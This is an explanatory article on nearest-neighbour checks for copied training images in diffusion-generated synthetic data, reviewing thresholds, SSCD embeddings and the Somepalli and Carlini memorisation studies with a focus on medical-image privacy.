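# Nearest-neighbour checks for copied training images in diffusion-generated synthetic data

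## How a nearest-neighbour check works

A nearest-neighbour check tests whether a generative model, a program trained on real images to make new ones, has copied any of its training images. For each synthetic image, the person running the check finds the most similar training image, called its nearest neighbour, and judges whether the two are close enough for the synthetic image to count as a copy. A copy is a synthetic image that reproduces a training image, or a recognisable part of one, apart from minor changes. Researchers often apply the check to diffusion models, the type of model behind image generators such as Stable Diffusion. The check matters most when the training images are private, such as patient scans.

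### Why hospitals want synthetic images

Hospitals hold large collections of scans that outside researchers could use, but privacy law often forbids sharing them. Removing names does not fully solve the problem, because outsiders can sometimes link de-identified records back to individuals. DuMont Schütte, Hetzel and colleagues (2021), in *Overcoming barriers to data sharing with medical image generation*, point out that many researchers need only patterns across a group, not data on particular patients. A set of invented patients with the same overall statistics would serve them equally well, and a hospital could send it anywhere.

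Recent results suggest that such sets can be useful. In *Diagnostically Meaningful, Privacy-aware Synthetic Chest CT via Class-Conditional Latent Sampling*, Thalhammer, Ogórek and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model on chest CT slices and used it to make synthetic slices with and without pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lung. Classifiers trained only on the synthetic slices reached an AUC (where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) of 0.862 on real test slices, against 0.872 for classifiers trained on real ones. On scans from a different source the gap was wider, 0.872 against 0.928.

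Public bodies are preparing for this kind of release. *D7.2 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies* (Brinkmann, Augello and colleagues, 2026), an EU-funded expert document without legal force, describes several uses. An authority might publish synthetic files so researchers can test their software before applying for the real data, or supply a synthetic set when the real records are too risky to release even with names replaced by codes.

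All of this depends on the patients being invented. If a synthetic scan is a copy, the hospital has published a real patient's scan under a label that leads people to treat it as harmless. The problem is worse for medical images than for tables of figures, because the image itself can contain identifying information. *Exploring the potential of generative artificial intelligence in medical image synthesis* (Khosravi, Purkayastha and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of facial features in a brain MRI. Brinkmann and colleagues warn that synthetic data is not inherently anonymous. The ICO, the UK data protection regulator, takes the same view in *Synthetic data*, which says that whether the data is anonymous depends on whether someone could infer the original personal information from it.

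### How a diffusion model can come to return a training image

A diffusion model is a denoiser. To train one, developers take a clean image $x$, pick a random point $t$ on a schedule that runs from no noise to nothing but noise, and mix in random noise $\varepsilon$. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, write the mixture as

$$x' = \sqrt{a_t}\,x + \sqrt{1-a_t}\,\varepsilon,$$

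where $a_t$ falls from 1 to 0 along the schedule. The network receives $x'$ and $t$ and outputs an estimate of the noise. Training adjusts the network to shrink the squared error of that estimate, over many images and many noise levels.

To generate an image, the user starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise each time, until a clean picture remains. Different starting noise normally gives a different picture. Many models also accept a label or text prompt that steers the result, such as "pulmonary embolism present".

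Nothing in this procedure discourages the model from returning a training image, and the training objective in fact rewards it. Suppose the training set consists of $N$ images $x_1, \dots, x_N$, and the network must guess the clean image behind a noisy one, $x$. Any of the $N$ could be the source. The guess with the smallest average squared error is a weighted average of all of them, which Dodson, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle*, give as

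$$m_\sigma(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,x_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\exp\left(-\|x-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2\right)}{\sum_{j}\exp\left(-\|x-x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2\right)}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the amount of noise and $\|x-x_i\|$ is the distance from the noisy image to training image $i$. With only two training images, at distances 1 and 2, the weights are about 0.59 and 0.41 when $\sigma$ is 2, and the guess is a blur of both. When $\sigma$ drops to 0.5, the nearer image has a weight above 0.99, and the guess is almost exactly that image. Since generation ends at low noise, a model that met its training objective perfectly would produce a training image.

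Real networks don't reach that perfect fit, which is why they can produce new images. How far they fall short depends heavily on the size of the training set. Dodson and colleagues trained the same type of model on 1,000 and on 50,000 small photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard research collection. They counted an output as memorised if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. The rate was 92.2% for the model trained on 1,000 images and 0% for the one trained on 50,000. They then swapped one network for the other during part of the generation process. Using the 50,000-image network only at middling noise levels cut the 1,000-image model's rate to 0%, while swapping at high or low noise barely changed it. So the copying is determined midway through generation, when the model settles which picture it is making, and the final clean-up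 preserves it.

Copying also depends on training time. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained models on between 128 and 32,768 small grey-scale face photographs. Good images appeared after roughly 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the set. Copies appeared later, at around 300 steps per training image, so the interval between the two widened as the set grew. By that rule, a model of the same design would begin copying 1,000 faces at about 300,000 steps and 10,000 faces at about 3 million. Larger networks reached both points sooner. A model can start copying its training set while its images look as good as before, so someone has to compare them with the training images to detect copying.

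### The steps of the check

The check starts with a batch of generated images. Thalhammer and colleagues, for example, used 38,000 synthetic CT slices. The checker then needs a representation of each synthetic and real image, which is a list of numbers that a computer can compare.

The simplest representation is the pixels themselves. For two images $a$ and $b$ with $d$ pixel values each, Carlini and colleagues use the Euclidean distance

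$$\ell_2(a,b) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}(a_i-b_i)^2}.$$

A distance of zero means the images are identical, and dividing by $d$ keeps the scale the same for large and small images. Saving an image as a JPEG at half quality moves it about 0.02 from the original. Pixel distance stays small under that sort of change but can become large when the content moves. Shifting an image of alternating black and white columns sideways by one pixel puts it at the maximum distance from the original, although any viewer would call it the same picture.

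An embedding avoids some of this. It is the list of numbers by which a neural network represents an image, and a suitably trained network gives similar lists to images that differ only by a shift or a crop. SSCD, an embedding that its developers trained specifically to recognise edited copies, is a common choice. It is also far shorter than the pixel list: a colour image of 512 by 512 pixels has 786,432 values, while embeddings usually run to some hundreds or a few thousand. The usual score for a pair of embeddings $u$ and $v$ is the cosine of the angle between them,

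$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}},$$

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

For each synthetic image, the checker ranks the training images by score and keeps the closest match. Thalhammer and colleagues compared 38,000 synthetic slices with 400,000 real ones, which meant scoring about 15 billion pairs for each measure. After matching, some researchers set a threshold and call every matched pair beyond it a copy, while others sort the matched pairs and look at the closest. Thalhammer and colleagues looked at the closest pairs, found visible differences in vessels, lung shape and soft tissue even in the best matches, and reported no direct copies.

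The choice of threshold can decide whether an image is flagged as a copy. Suppose a synthetic image has the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and the training set holds three images with embeddings (0.6, 0.8), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each embedding has length 1, so the cosine similarity of two embeddings is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. The synthetic image scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 against (0.6, 0.8), 0.80 against (1, 0) and 0.60 against (0, 1), so its nearest neighbour is (0.6, 0.8). The check flags the image as a copy if the threshold is 0.95, but not if it is 0.97.

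### Four choices that decide the result

The threshold is one of four choices that can change a result from pass to fail, and it has no standard value. Brinkmann and colleagues expect health authorities to compare similarity measures with criteria fixed in advance, but leave the criteria to each case. One way to set a threshold is to measure how similar real images are to each other. Thalhammer and colleagues did this for a filter applied before the image generator. Their model builds each slice from a code of 512 numbers, and they discarded any new code that was closer to a real patient's code than 95% of real codes are to their own nearest neighbours. This bases the threshold on the data, but it is still a guess at the null distribution, which is the range of scores a model would produce if it had copied nothing.

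The choice of representation matters because scores from different measures are not on the same scale. In the CT study, the median similarity between a synthetic slice and its closest real slice was 0.686 by SSCD and 0.933 by pixel correlation, which measures how closely two images' brightness patterns match. With pixel correlation, a cut-off of 0.9 would have flagged more than half of the slices, though the closest pairs were visibly different. The measures also differ in which copies they detect. When Thalhammer and colleagues made artificial copies of real slices, pixel correlation reliably found those that kept the original layout, and SSCD also found those that had been shifted or rotated. *A Novel Metric for Detecting Memorization in Generative Models* (2025), a study of brain MRI, raises the concern that measures built for everyday photographs respond to broad structure and can miss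 the fine anatomy that distinguishes one patient from another.

The result also depends on which real images the checker searches, because it cannot find copies of any others. In *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?*, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2022) had storage for only 12 million of the more than 2 billion images used to train Stable Diffusion, so they treated their count of copies as an underestimate. In the CT study, the model had trained on 200,000 slices but the codes came from another 200,000, so searching only the training slices would have left out the patients the filter was meant to protect.

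Finally, the result depends on the number of images generated. If a model returns a particular scan once in every 10,000 attempts, a batch of 1,000 will miss it about nine times in ten. Carlini and colleagues, who were searching for copies, generated 500 images for each text prompt they tried and about a million from their CIFAR-10 models. *Scalable next-scale autoregression for medical image generation across anatomical regions* (2026) instead uses generated sets half, equal to and twice the size of the training set. The number matters more when a hospital shares the model rather than a fixed set of images, which Khosravi and colleagues call "a model as a dataset", because recipients can keep generating images after the check.

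### Counting the errors

A false positive is a flagged pair in which the synthetic image is not a copy. Carlini and colleagues found many on CIFAR-10, where nearly all the images flagged at a strict pixel-distance threshold of 0.05 were plain blue skies or green landscapes. Such images resemble one another even without copying. A false negative is a copy that the check fails to flag.

Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of true copies that the check flags. Specificity is the share of non-copies that it clears, and the false positive rate is 1 minus the specificity. Raising the threshold can increase specificity but reduce sensitivity. In the toy example, a threshold of 0.97 misses a copy if (0.6, 0.8) was the source, and a threshold of 0.95 wrongly flags the generated image if it was not.

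The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises a score across all thresholds. In copy detection, it is the probability that a randomly chosen copy scores higher than a randomly chosen non-copy. When copies are rare, a check with a high AUC can still produce mostly false alarms. For example, if 50 of 10,050 synthetic images are copies, a check with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity flags 45 copies and 100 non-copies, so more than two-thirds of the alarms are false. Calculating any of these figures also requires knowing which images are copies, and with a real model nobody knows this beforehand. Researchers can use artificial copies instead, as in the CT study, but these test only the kinds of alteration that the researchers thought to make.

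### Copying, extraction and membership inference

Copying occurs when a model's output contains a training image, or a recognisable part of one, whether or not anyone was trying to obtain it. Extraction means recovering a training image by generating from the model. Membership inference means working out whether a given image was in the training set, without needing the model to reproduce it.

Somepalli and colleagues observe that a model may retain enough about its training images to permit membership inference and yet never generate one of them by accident. The same similarity scores can be used to detect copies or to infer membership, depending on the direction of the search. A copy check starts from a synthetic image and searches the real ones. *Scalable next-scale autoregression* starts from a real image, takes its highest cosine similarity to any generated image, and uses that number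 as evidence of whether the real image was in the training set.

### An early example: chest X-rays and brain scans in 2021

Researchers ran nearest-neighbour checks before diffusion models became dominant. DuMont Schütte and colleagues trained generative adversarial networks (GANs) on 117,168 chest X-rays and 173,271 brain CT slices. In a GAN, one network makes images while another tries to tell them from real ones.

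For the check, they used a classifier they had already trained to recognise medical findings in the real images, and took the 1,024 numbers in its final layer as the embedding. They reasoned that this would make the search less sensitive to shifts and rotations than comparing pixels. They drew synthetic images at random, found the training image with the smallest cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) to each, and set the pairs side by side. The paired images differed considerably, so they concluded that the GAN "did not simply memorise training data" and was therefore likely to protect private information.

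The pairs support a narrower claim, that the model did not routinely copy. A random sample is likely to miss rare copies. If one synthetic image in 1,000 were a copy, a panel of 20 random images would contain none 98% of the time. Five years later, Thalhammer and colleagues sorted all the synthetic images by similarity and inspected the top of the list, where copies are more likely to appear. The embedding is another weakness, because a network trained to recognise disease may not distinguish between two patients who have the same one. DuMont Schütte and colleagues acknowledged that their study gave no mathematical guarantee of privacy, and suggested a formal analysis using differential privacy, which limits how much any one training record can change the result of training.

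## The Somepalli study of Stable Diffusion and smaller models

Somepalli and colleagues at the University of Maryland and New York University posted their study in December 2022, and CVPR, a computer vision conference, published it in 2023. They asked whether diffusion models copy their training images and whether larger training sets prevent it. They trained small models on photographs of faces and flowers, then tested a larger model of everyday objects and finally Stable Diffusion. Later work on copying often uses the study's cut-off of 0.5 on the SSCD score and its figure of 1.88% for Stable Diffusion.

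### What counted as a copy

Somepalli and colleagues say that a generated image replicates content if it contains an object, in the foreground or background, that appears identically in a training image. They disregard minor variations like the flips, crops and colour changes that developers routinely apply to training images as data augmentation.

Somepalli and colleagues based their definition of copying on copyright. They expected legal disputes to concern particular objects, and they left out style because it is subjective to judge and imitating it usually isn't infringement. An image can therefore count as a copy even when most of it is new. For example, a synthetic X-ray would count if it reproduced one patient's fracture in an otherwise invented arm. Carlini and colleagues, who were trying to extract near-exact copies of whole images, set a much stricter standard.

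The group's definition has no numerical threshold. They wrote that the amount of similarity needed is subjective and that some of their cases fall into a grey area, so they showed examples and left readers to judge. They used the 0.5 cut-off to find those examples.

### Choosing a detector

The group needed an embedding that would place a copy near its source, so they compared ten networks on ten test sets. Because no labelled dataset matched their definition of a copy, they built five by making artificial copies. For two, they cut an object or its background out of one photograph, flipped, blurred or recoloured it, and pasted it into another. For the third, they pasted a square patch of one photograph into another at a random position. For the last two, they kept part of a photograph and generated the rest with a diffusion model. The other five were standard tests of image retrieval, such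 as finding other photographs of the same Oxford building.

They scored the networks by mean average precision. For each query image, the network ranks the whole set by similarity, and average precision measures how near the top the true matches come. If a query's two true matches rank first and third, its average precision is (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83. The table shows the mean over all queries, as a percentage, for the three networks that did best overall.

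| Test set | SSCD | DINO with split-product | Swin Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasted objects or backgrounds, MS COCO photographs | 67.0 | 46.4 | 24.5 |
| Pasted objects or backgrounds, Pascal VOC photographs | 65.8 | 45.3 | 24.3 |
| Pasted square patch | 89.8 | 93.5 | 74.8 |
| Half of the photograph kept, rest invented | 99.9 | 98.9 | 40.7 |
| Square patch kept, 80% invented | 96.1 | 95.9 | 14.8 |
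| Oxford landmarks | 30.2 | 32.1 | 40.1 |
| Paris landmarks | 45.8 | 45.4 | 72.1 |
| Kinds of bird | 2.0 | 5.8 | 15.5 |
| Mixed retrieval set (GPR1200) | 31.4 | 29.4 | 54.1 |
| Objects in varied settings (INSTRE) | 53.5 | 50.1 | 68.5 |
| Average rank among the ten networks | 4.2 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

Somepalli and colleagues name DINO with split-product as the best on average, although Swin tied with it and SSCD was a tenth of a rank behind. The average combines tests of copy detection with tests of other kinds of matching. A landmark test, for example, rewards a network for matching two separate photographs of one building, which a copy detector should treat as different images. SSCD's score of 2.0 on birds therefore does not show that it is bad at finding copies. SSCD came first on four of the five sets of artificial copies, and DINO with split-product beat it on pasted patches. But SSCD's scores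 of about 66 on the pasted-object sets are far from perfect, and the definition of copying centres on objects lifted from one picture into another.

Copies produced by diffusion models may also be harder to find than hand-made ones. In *Image Copy Detection for Diffusion Models*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) argue that existing detectors are accurate on hand-made copies but don't account for those from diffusion models. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to make 40,000 image pairs for training a specialised detector.

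### What SSCD learns

Pizzi, Dutta Roy and colleagues built SSCD at Meta for content moderation and described it in *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection* (2022). It is meant to help the platform recognise an image that a moderator has already ruled on when someone uploads it again with a crop, a caption or a filter. They define two images as copies only if both come from the same two-dimensional source image, so two photographs of one object don't count.

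During training, the network receives two altered versions of each image. It learns to give them similar embeddings and to give different images dissimilar ones. The alterations include flips, crops, blur, rotation, overlaid text and emoji, JPEG compression and mixtures of two images. Pizzi and colleagues added a term to the training objective that pushes unrelated images apart:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\left(\min_{j}\|z_i-z_j\|\right).$$

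Here $z_i$ is the embedding of image $i$, $N$ is the number of images in the batch, and the minimum runs over images that don't share a source with image $i$. Because of the logarithm, the penalty grows steeply as the nearest unrelated embedding gets very close, and hardly changes when it is far away. This penalty spreads the embeddings out, which makes the same score more comparable across images.

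A copy detector applies a single threshold to every image, so its scores need to be comparable across images. Pizzi and colleagues point out that this is harder than ordinary retrieval, where only the order of the results counts. The ten-network benchmark measured only order, so a network could get a perfect result by ranking the true copy first for every query, even if the copy scored 0.4 for one query and 0.9 for another. The benchmark is therefore a good reason to choose SSCD, but it doesn't justify the 0.5 threshold.

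Pizzi and colleagues also intended SSCD as the first of two stages. It produces a shortlist, and a slower comparison of local detail then confirms or rejects each candidate. In the Stable Diffusion study, the researchers checked the candidates by eye instead of using that second stage.

### Why a single score can miss a collage

An ordinary similarity score compares whole images, which causes trouble when a model combines pieces of several training images. Somepalli and colleagues imagine a generated picture containing a car from one photograph and a tree from another. A good detector should place the picture close to both. But distances obey the triangle inequality, which here gives

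$$d(\text{car},\text{tree}) \le d(\text{generated},\text{car}) + d(\text{generated},\text{tree}).$$

If both distances on the right are small, the one on the left must be small too. The detector would then rate the car photograph and the tree photograph as similar, although they have nothing in common.

The same limit applies to cosine scores. If the generated picture scores 0.9 against both photographs, it lies about 26 degrees from each, so the photographs are at most 52 degrees apart and score at least 0.62 against each other. If the two photographs score 0 against each other, as unrelated images should, the generated picture cannot score above 0.71 against both, so a threshold higher than that would miss at least one of the two sources.

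To get round this, the group cut each embedding into chunks, compared each chunk only with the corresponding chunk of the other image, and kept the highest result:

$$s_{\text{split}}(u,v) = \max_{k}\; u_k\cdot v_k,$$

where $u_k$ and $v_k$ are the $k$-th chunks. They called this the split-product. It suits networks known as vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and keep a separate list of numbers for each. The DINO network in the benchmark is one of these. DINO is a method for training on unlabelled images, and its embeddings already had a good record at matching pictures of the same object.

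Suppose each image has a left chunk and a right chunk, and that identical content gives a product of 1 and unrelated content gives 0. The generated picture has the car on the left and the tree on the right. The first photograph has the car on the left and the sea on the right, and the second has a wall on the left and the tree on the right. The cosine of the whole embeddings averages the two chunks, so the generated picture scores 0.5 against each photograph, but its split-product with each is 1. The two photographs still score 0 against each other, because one matches the picture on the left and the other matches it on the right.

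Taking the maximum means that one matching patch of plain background can be enough for a high score. The group found that the two scores often returned different but suitable matches, with the split-product responding more to meaning and the ordinary product more to pixel-level likeness. *The Persistence of Cultural Memory* (2025), a later study of how image generators reuse famous pictures, supports the worry about whole-image scores. It compared its own measure with SSCD and another whole-image score, and concluded that such scores can detect broad resemblance but are less reliable for measuring how much of an image a model has reused when the copying is partial.

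### Faces, flowers and a baseline

The group's smaller models did not use text prompts. For faces, they trained one model on 300 photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and another on 3,000. For the full set of about 30,000, they used a model others had already trained. For flowers, they trained models on 100, 1,083 and 8,189 photographs. They then generated 10,000 images from each face model and 5,000 from each flower model, and inspected the 20 with the highest scores.

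The 300-face model mostly produced near-duplicates of its training images, and the 3,000-face model occasionally produced obvious copies. The closest matches from the full-set model were similar to training photographs but not identical. The flower models followed the same pattern. Somepalli and colleagues used each image in the two smaller face sets 4,000 times in training, so repetition per image does not explain the difference between those two models. The comparison with the full-set model is harder to interpret because it had a different training history as well as more data.

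To interpret the scores, the group needed to know how similar unrelated photographs in the same collection are. They took random training images and found each one's closest match among the rest of the training set. For a generated image $g$ and a training image $x$, the two quantities are

$$s(g) = \max_{x'\in T}\operatorname{sim}(g,x'), \qquad b(x) = \max_{x'\in T,\;x'\neq x}\operatorname{sim}(x,x'),$$

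where $T$ is the training set and sim is the similarity score. The group plotted a histogram of each. If the model invents new faces as varied as the real ones, a generated face should be about as close to its nearest training face as one real face is to its nearest neighbour, and the histograms should overlap. If the generated images lie well to the right, the model is staying closer to its training images than those images are to each other.

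For the 300-face model, most generated images had very high scores. For the full-set model, the two histograms overlapped heavily, and the generated images had no long tail of high scores. Somepalli and colleagues concluded that, on average, the full-set model copied its training images no more than those images copied one another.

This result describes the average, so it doesn't rule out a few copies. Ten copies among 10,000 generated images would change the histogram by only 0.1%, and a reader could easily miss them. Duplicates in the training set also make copies harder to spot because they raise the baseline. A small share of the CelebA photographs scored above 0.9 against another photograph in the set, so a true copy scoring 0.95 would not have looked unusual. Comparison with the baseline is good evidence of how a model generally behaves, but weaker evidence of whether it ever copied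 someone's photograph.

### The ImageNet model

The group next tested a ready-made model trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs labelled by class, with roughly 1,000 per class. Given a class such as "peacock", the model generates a picture of one. The group picked 100 classes at random and generated 1,000 images for each.

No score passed 0.65. When the group checked the highest-scoring pairs in each class, they found very similar images but no exact copies. The top scores were higher for classes whose training images already resemble each other, with a correlation of 0.6 across the 100 classes. Theatre curtains, peacocks and bananas scored highest, while sea lions, bees and swings were near the bottom. As with the blue skies on CIFAR-10, such similarity need not mean copying.

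Even if the search would have caught every copy, finding none in 100,000 images is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 100,000. The result also makes the 0.5 cut-off harder to interpret, because images could score above 0.6 on ImageNet without being copies, while the group used Stable Diffusion images above 0.5 as their pool of likely copies. The scores may not be comparable, though, since the paper does not state which embedding produced the ImageNet scores.

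### Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion v1.4 makes images from text. Its developers first trained it on over 2 billion images from LAION, a public collection of captioned web images, and then on 600 million images filtered for quality. Somepalli and colleagues searched a more selective subset, LAION Aesthetics v2 6+, whose 12 million images were also used in the last rounds of training. They used SSCD for this search because it ran much faster than DINO with split-product, but SSCD gives only a single score for the whole image, which works less well on collages.

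Somepalli et al. drew 9,000 captions at random from the 12 million and generated one image per caption. For each image, they found the training image with the highest SSCD score. About 170 images (1.88%) scored above 0.5.

Among these they found several types of copying. One generated picture reproduced the sofa and wall from an advertisement, with a different painting on the wall. Another copied only the background of a party photograph. Certain phrases triggered particular images. Adding "Canvas Wall Art Print" to a prompt produced the same sofa about 20% of the time. Prompts for Hokusai's "The Great Wave off Kanagawa" kept producing its wave shape even after the researchers cut the prompt to little more than "painting" and "wave". Prompts that named famous paintings often produced recognisable versions of them.

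None of the generated images matched the image whose caption had prompted it. Captions often describe their images poorly, and the model responds to words that many images share. The group could find these copies only by searching the wider set, since comparing each output with its captioned original would have found nothing.

The group also asked whether copied images had appeared in the training data more than once. They counted two images as duplicates if the pair scored above 0.95 on SSCD. A random training image had 11.6 duplicates on average, while the training image closest to a generated image had 3.1. This surprised them, since duplication is the obvious explanation for copying. But among closest matches that scored above 0.5 against the generated image, the average was 34.1.

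The high figure for random images may partly reflect the fact that a random draw is more likely to return a picture with many copies. Suppose a collection holds 1,000 pictures that appear once and one that appears 100 times. The average picture appears about 1.1 times, but a random draw from the 1,100 files returns the repeated picture one time in eleven, so the average count for drawn files is 10. Heavily duplicated pictures can therefore raise the average for random images without being more likely to turn up as matches. The average of 34.1 for close matches is suggestive, but it may rest on few images. If the close matches came from the same 1,000 generations as the other averages, there would be only about 19 of them at the 1.88% rate, and one or two very common pictures could account for much of the average.

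Duplication cannot fully explain the copying. Somepalli and colleagues note that their small face and flower models copied heavily from training sets unlikely to contain duplicates. They also point out that, for the same number of training updates, repeating every image 1,000 times would give the same model as repeating none. They suspect that text prompts, very uneven repetition, and enough training to overfit part of the data combined to cause the copying in Stable Diffusion.

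### Reading 1.88% as a copying rate

The 1.88% figure can look like a single measure of how much the model copies. The paper's conclusion encourages this reading by giving the figure right after saying that a non-trivial amount of copying occurs. The group's follow-up paper says the earlier study found that 0.5–2% of generated images were partial object-level duplicates.

The group measured the share of images above a score they used to select examples. They reported seeing "a significant amount of copying" above 0.5 but not how many of the 170 images were copies, so nobody can calculate the cut-off's precision, meaning the share of flagged images that are true copies. Chance in the choice of the 9,000 captions is a smaller problem, adding about 0.3 percentage points of uncertainty either way.

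Some of the errors would make the 1.88% estimate too low. The search covered less than 0.6% of the training data, and the group showed one copy that the search missed, a generated version of Edvard Munch's "The Scream". Its source was among the 600 million images but not the 12 million searched. SSCD will also have missed some copies whose sources were in the searched set. Dividing 1.88% by 0.006 would not correct for the limited search, because the searched images were not a random sample. They came from the last rounds of training, and the prompts came from their captions.

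Other errors raise the estimated rate of copying. The group acknowledged that captions from the training data may produce more copying than other prompts, because they contain phrases that the model associates with particular images. They could not correct for this because there is no agreed sample of typical prompts, and experienced users also favour such phrases. False positives raise the estimate too.

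Somepalli and colleagues are right that their count leaves out any copies of training images they did not search. But the 1.88% figure is an underestimate only if the missed copies outnumber the false positives among the 170 matches. The study's solid result is that a model trained on billions of images can reproduce parts of them in response to prompts that did not ask for them, as the pairs it prints show.

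### Captions and duplicates in the follow-up

Five months later, Somepalli, Singla and colleagues (2023) addressed two of these problems in *Understanding and Mitigating Copying in Diffusion Models*. They generated images with Stable Diffusion 2.1 from 100,000 prompts written by real users, then searched about 400 million training images, which they estimated to be roughly 40% of the dataset. About 1,200 of the generated images, or 1.2%, scored above 0.5.

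The rate is lower than 1.88% even though the search covered more than 30 times as many images. The cause is uncertain because the prompts and the model both changed, and the developers of version 2.1 had removed many duplicates before training. The new paper words its finding more carefully, stating that a score above 0.5 means that images "may be duplicates". Its appendix shows high-scoring pairs that are not copies, usually because the generated image has a simple texture or shares a style with its match. SSCD also made errors on cartoon images, possibly because its training data was mostly real photographs.

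The rest of the paper examines why copying happens. The researchers searched 8 million LAION images for groups of duplicates and kept about 50 groups with at least 250 images each. They prompted Stable Diffusion with 40 captions from each group. Version 1.4 reproduced some of the images, but only from groups whose captions were also similar. Version 2.1 reproduced almost none.

They then ran controlled experiments by fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 2.1, continuing its training on smaller sets such as LAION-10k, which contained 10,000 images. To measure copying, they generated 4,000 images and took the 95th percentile of their top SSCD scores, so a value of 0.64 means that one image in twenty scored above 0.64. They preferred this to the mean because copies are a minority and the other images would pull the mean down.

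Captions strongly affected copying. Models copied least when every training image had the same caption and most when each image had a specific, accurate caption. Copying fell in between when each image was captioned with different random words. Somepalli and colleagues compare a specific caption to a key that retrieves one image from the model's memory, and a key works better if it relates to the image.

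Somepalli et al. found that copying rose with the number of repeats when they repeated an image together with its caption, but fell when they gave the repeated image a different caption each time. On LAION-10k, the 95th-percentile score was 0.638 with no duplicates and 0.663 when they oversampled some images fivefold with their captions. Training on 20 machine-written captions per image, as well as the original, cut these scores to 0.420 and 0.470. This was the most effective training-time remedy they tried.

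The LAION-10k model trained without duplicates scored above the training-to-training baseline, while the original Stable Diffusion 2.1 scored much lower on the same images, so the fine-tuned model had picked up the copying during fine-tuning on 10,000 images. Copied images tended to be simple, with a correlation of about −0.3 between an image's complexity and its similarity score. A hospital that fine-tunes a public model on scans, each with its own written report, would be combining a small dataset with very specific captions. The group found copying under those conditions, though its experiments did not use scans.

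### What became of the 0.5 cut-off

The two Somepalli papers use several cut-offs. They use 0.95 to define duplicates within LAION-Aesthetics, 0.7 to form groups of near-identical images, 0.6 to separate high-similarity images in the complexity analysis, and 0.4 as evidence of copying from known duplicate groups. They use the 0.5 rule to pick out generated images worth examining.

Later researchers have often raised the similarity threshold. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) counts a prompt as memorised if at least one of 20 generated images scores above 0.7 against the training image paired with that prompt. Comparing with the paired image makes sense because the prompts were already suspected of triggering copies. *Generalization of Diffusion Models Arises with a Balanced Representation Space* (2025) labels images above 0.9 as memorised and those below 0.5 as new, leaving the rest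 unlabelled. An image scoring 0.6 would be one of the 170 in the 2022 study but would have no label in this one.

The appropriate similarity cut-off also depends on how alike the real images are. *Generating Synthetic Human Blastocyst Images for In-Vitro Fertilization Blastocyst Grading* (2025) rejects the threshold of 0.6 used in earlier work on varied web images, because all embryos look similar. It uses 0.85 instead, which its researchers chose after altering real images to see how they scored and comparing generated images with their closest matches. They then checked 50 random images for each model and setting, which is a small sample for finding rare copies.

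What an SSCD score means also depends on the version of the detector. *sscd copy detection*, the documentation for the detector's code, gives a threshold of 0.75 for one version, above which 90% of flagged pairs are copies. The 90% figure comes from a test collection called DISC, in which 10,000 of the 50,000 query images are true copies. The same threshold would produce a larger share of false alarms in a batch of synthetic images where copies are much rarer. Somepalli and colleagues used a different version, trained on ImageNet, and *Broken Memories* (2026), which proposes a way to detect memorised prompts, uses a third, larger one. A score of 0.5 may not mean the same thing in all three. Some researchers add a second measure as a cross-check. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026) reports a DINO-based search alongside SSCD, and both show less copying with its method.

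*Filtering Memorization from Parameter-Space in Diffusion Models* (2026) tests a method for removing copying from fine-tuned models, using planted images that appear up to 100 times in the training set. After treatment, the similarity scores are still around 0.5, which the paper says earlier work associates with a low likelihood of memorisation. In the 2022 study, however, the researchers began to find copies above 0.5. Both papers interpret the score without a null distribution, and Majhi and Bagchi (2026) argue in *The Null Is the Hard Part* that this can lead to wrong conclusions.

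## Extracting training images from Stable Diffusion, Imagen and small models

A cut-off of 0.5 on the SSCD score assumes that a given score means the same thing for every image. In January 2023, Carlini and colleagues reported that fixed cut-offs on pixel distance fail because a given distance does not mean the same thing for every image. They instead judged each match against the other training images near it. They also measured how much a model reveals about training images it was not seen to copy, and found that this leak was much larger than the leak from copying.

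### What counts as an extracted image

Somepalli and colleagues left readers to judge how much similarity makes a copy. Carlini and colleagues wrote their standard as an inequality. A training image $x$ is extractable from a model $f$ if some efficient procedure $A$, which does not receive $x$, can produce an image $\hat{x} = A(f)$ such that

$$\ell(x,\hat{x}) \le \delta.$$

Here $\ell$ is a distance and $\delta$ is the threshold below which two images count as the same. For Stable Diffusion, $\ell$ is pixel distance, which has a maximum of 1, and $\delta = 0.15$. The best-known example, a portrait the model generated when prompted with the sitter's name, is only 0.031 from the training image it copies.

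The condition that $A$ does not receive $x$ is needed because people can often find an input that makes a generator reproduce a given picture, even one the model never saw. Without the condition, almost any image would count as extracted.

The definition is deliberately narrow. It excludes new but recognisable portraits of real people, which can still harm those people's privacy, and the partial copies that made up much of the Somepalli group's evidence.

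A second definition accounts for repetition. An image is "$(k,\ell,\delta)$-eidetically memorised" if it is extractable and at most $k$ training images lie within $\delta$ of it. A small $k$ is the worrying case for a hospital, because the model has then memorised an image with few near-copies in the training data. A large $k$ allows for images with many near-copies, such as a famous poster that appears all over the web.

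### Why a fixed pixel distance fails

Carlini and colleagues found copying hardest to measure in their smaller models, which they trained on CIFAR-10. These models take no text prompt, so the group could not know in advance which training image a generated one might be copying. They had to compare about a million generated images with all 50,000 training images, or roughly 52 billion pairs. With that many comparisons, a plain image will have a close neighbour by chance.

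The 0.05 cut-off, a third of the distance the paper allowed for Stable Diffusion, flagged almost only blue skies and green landscapes. Only one of the sample matches printed in the paper, a car, was a true copy.

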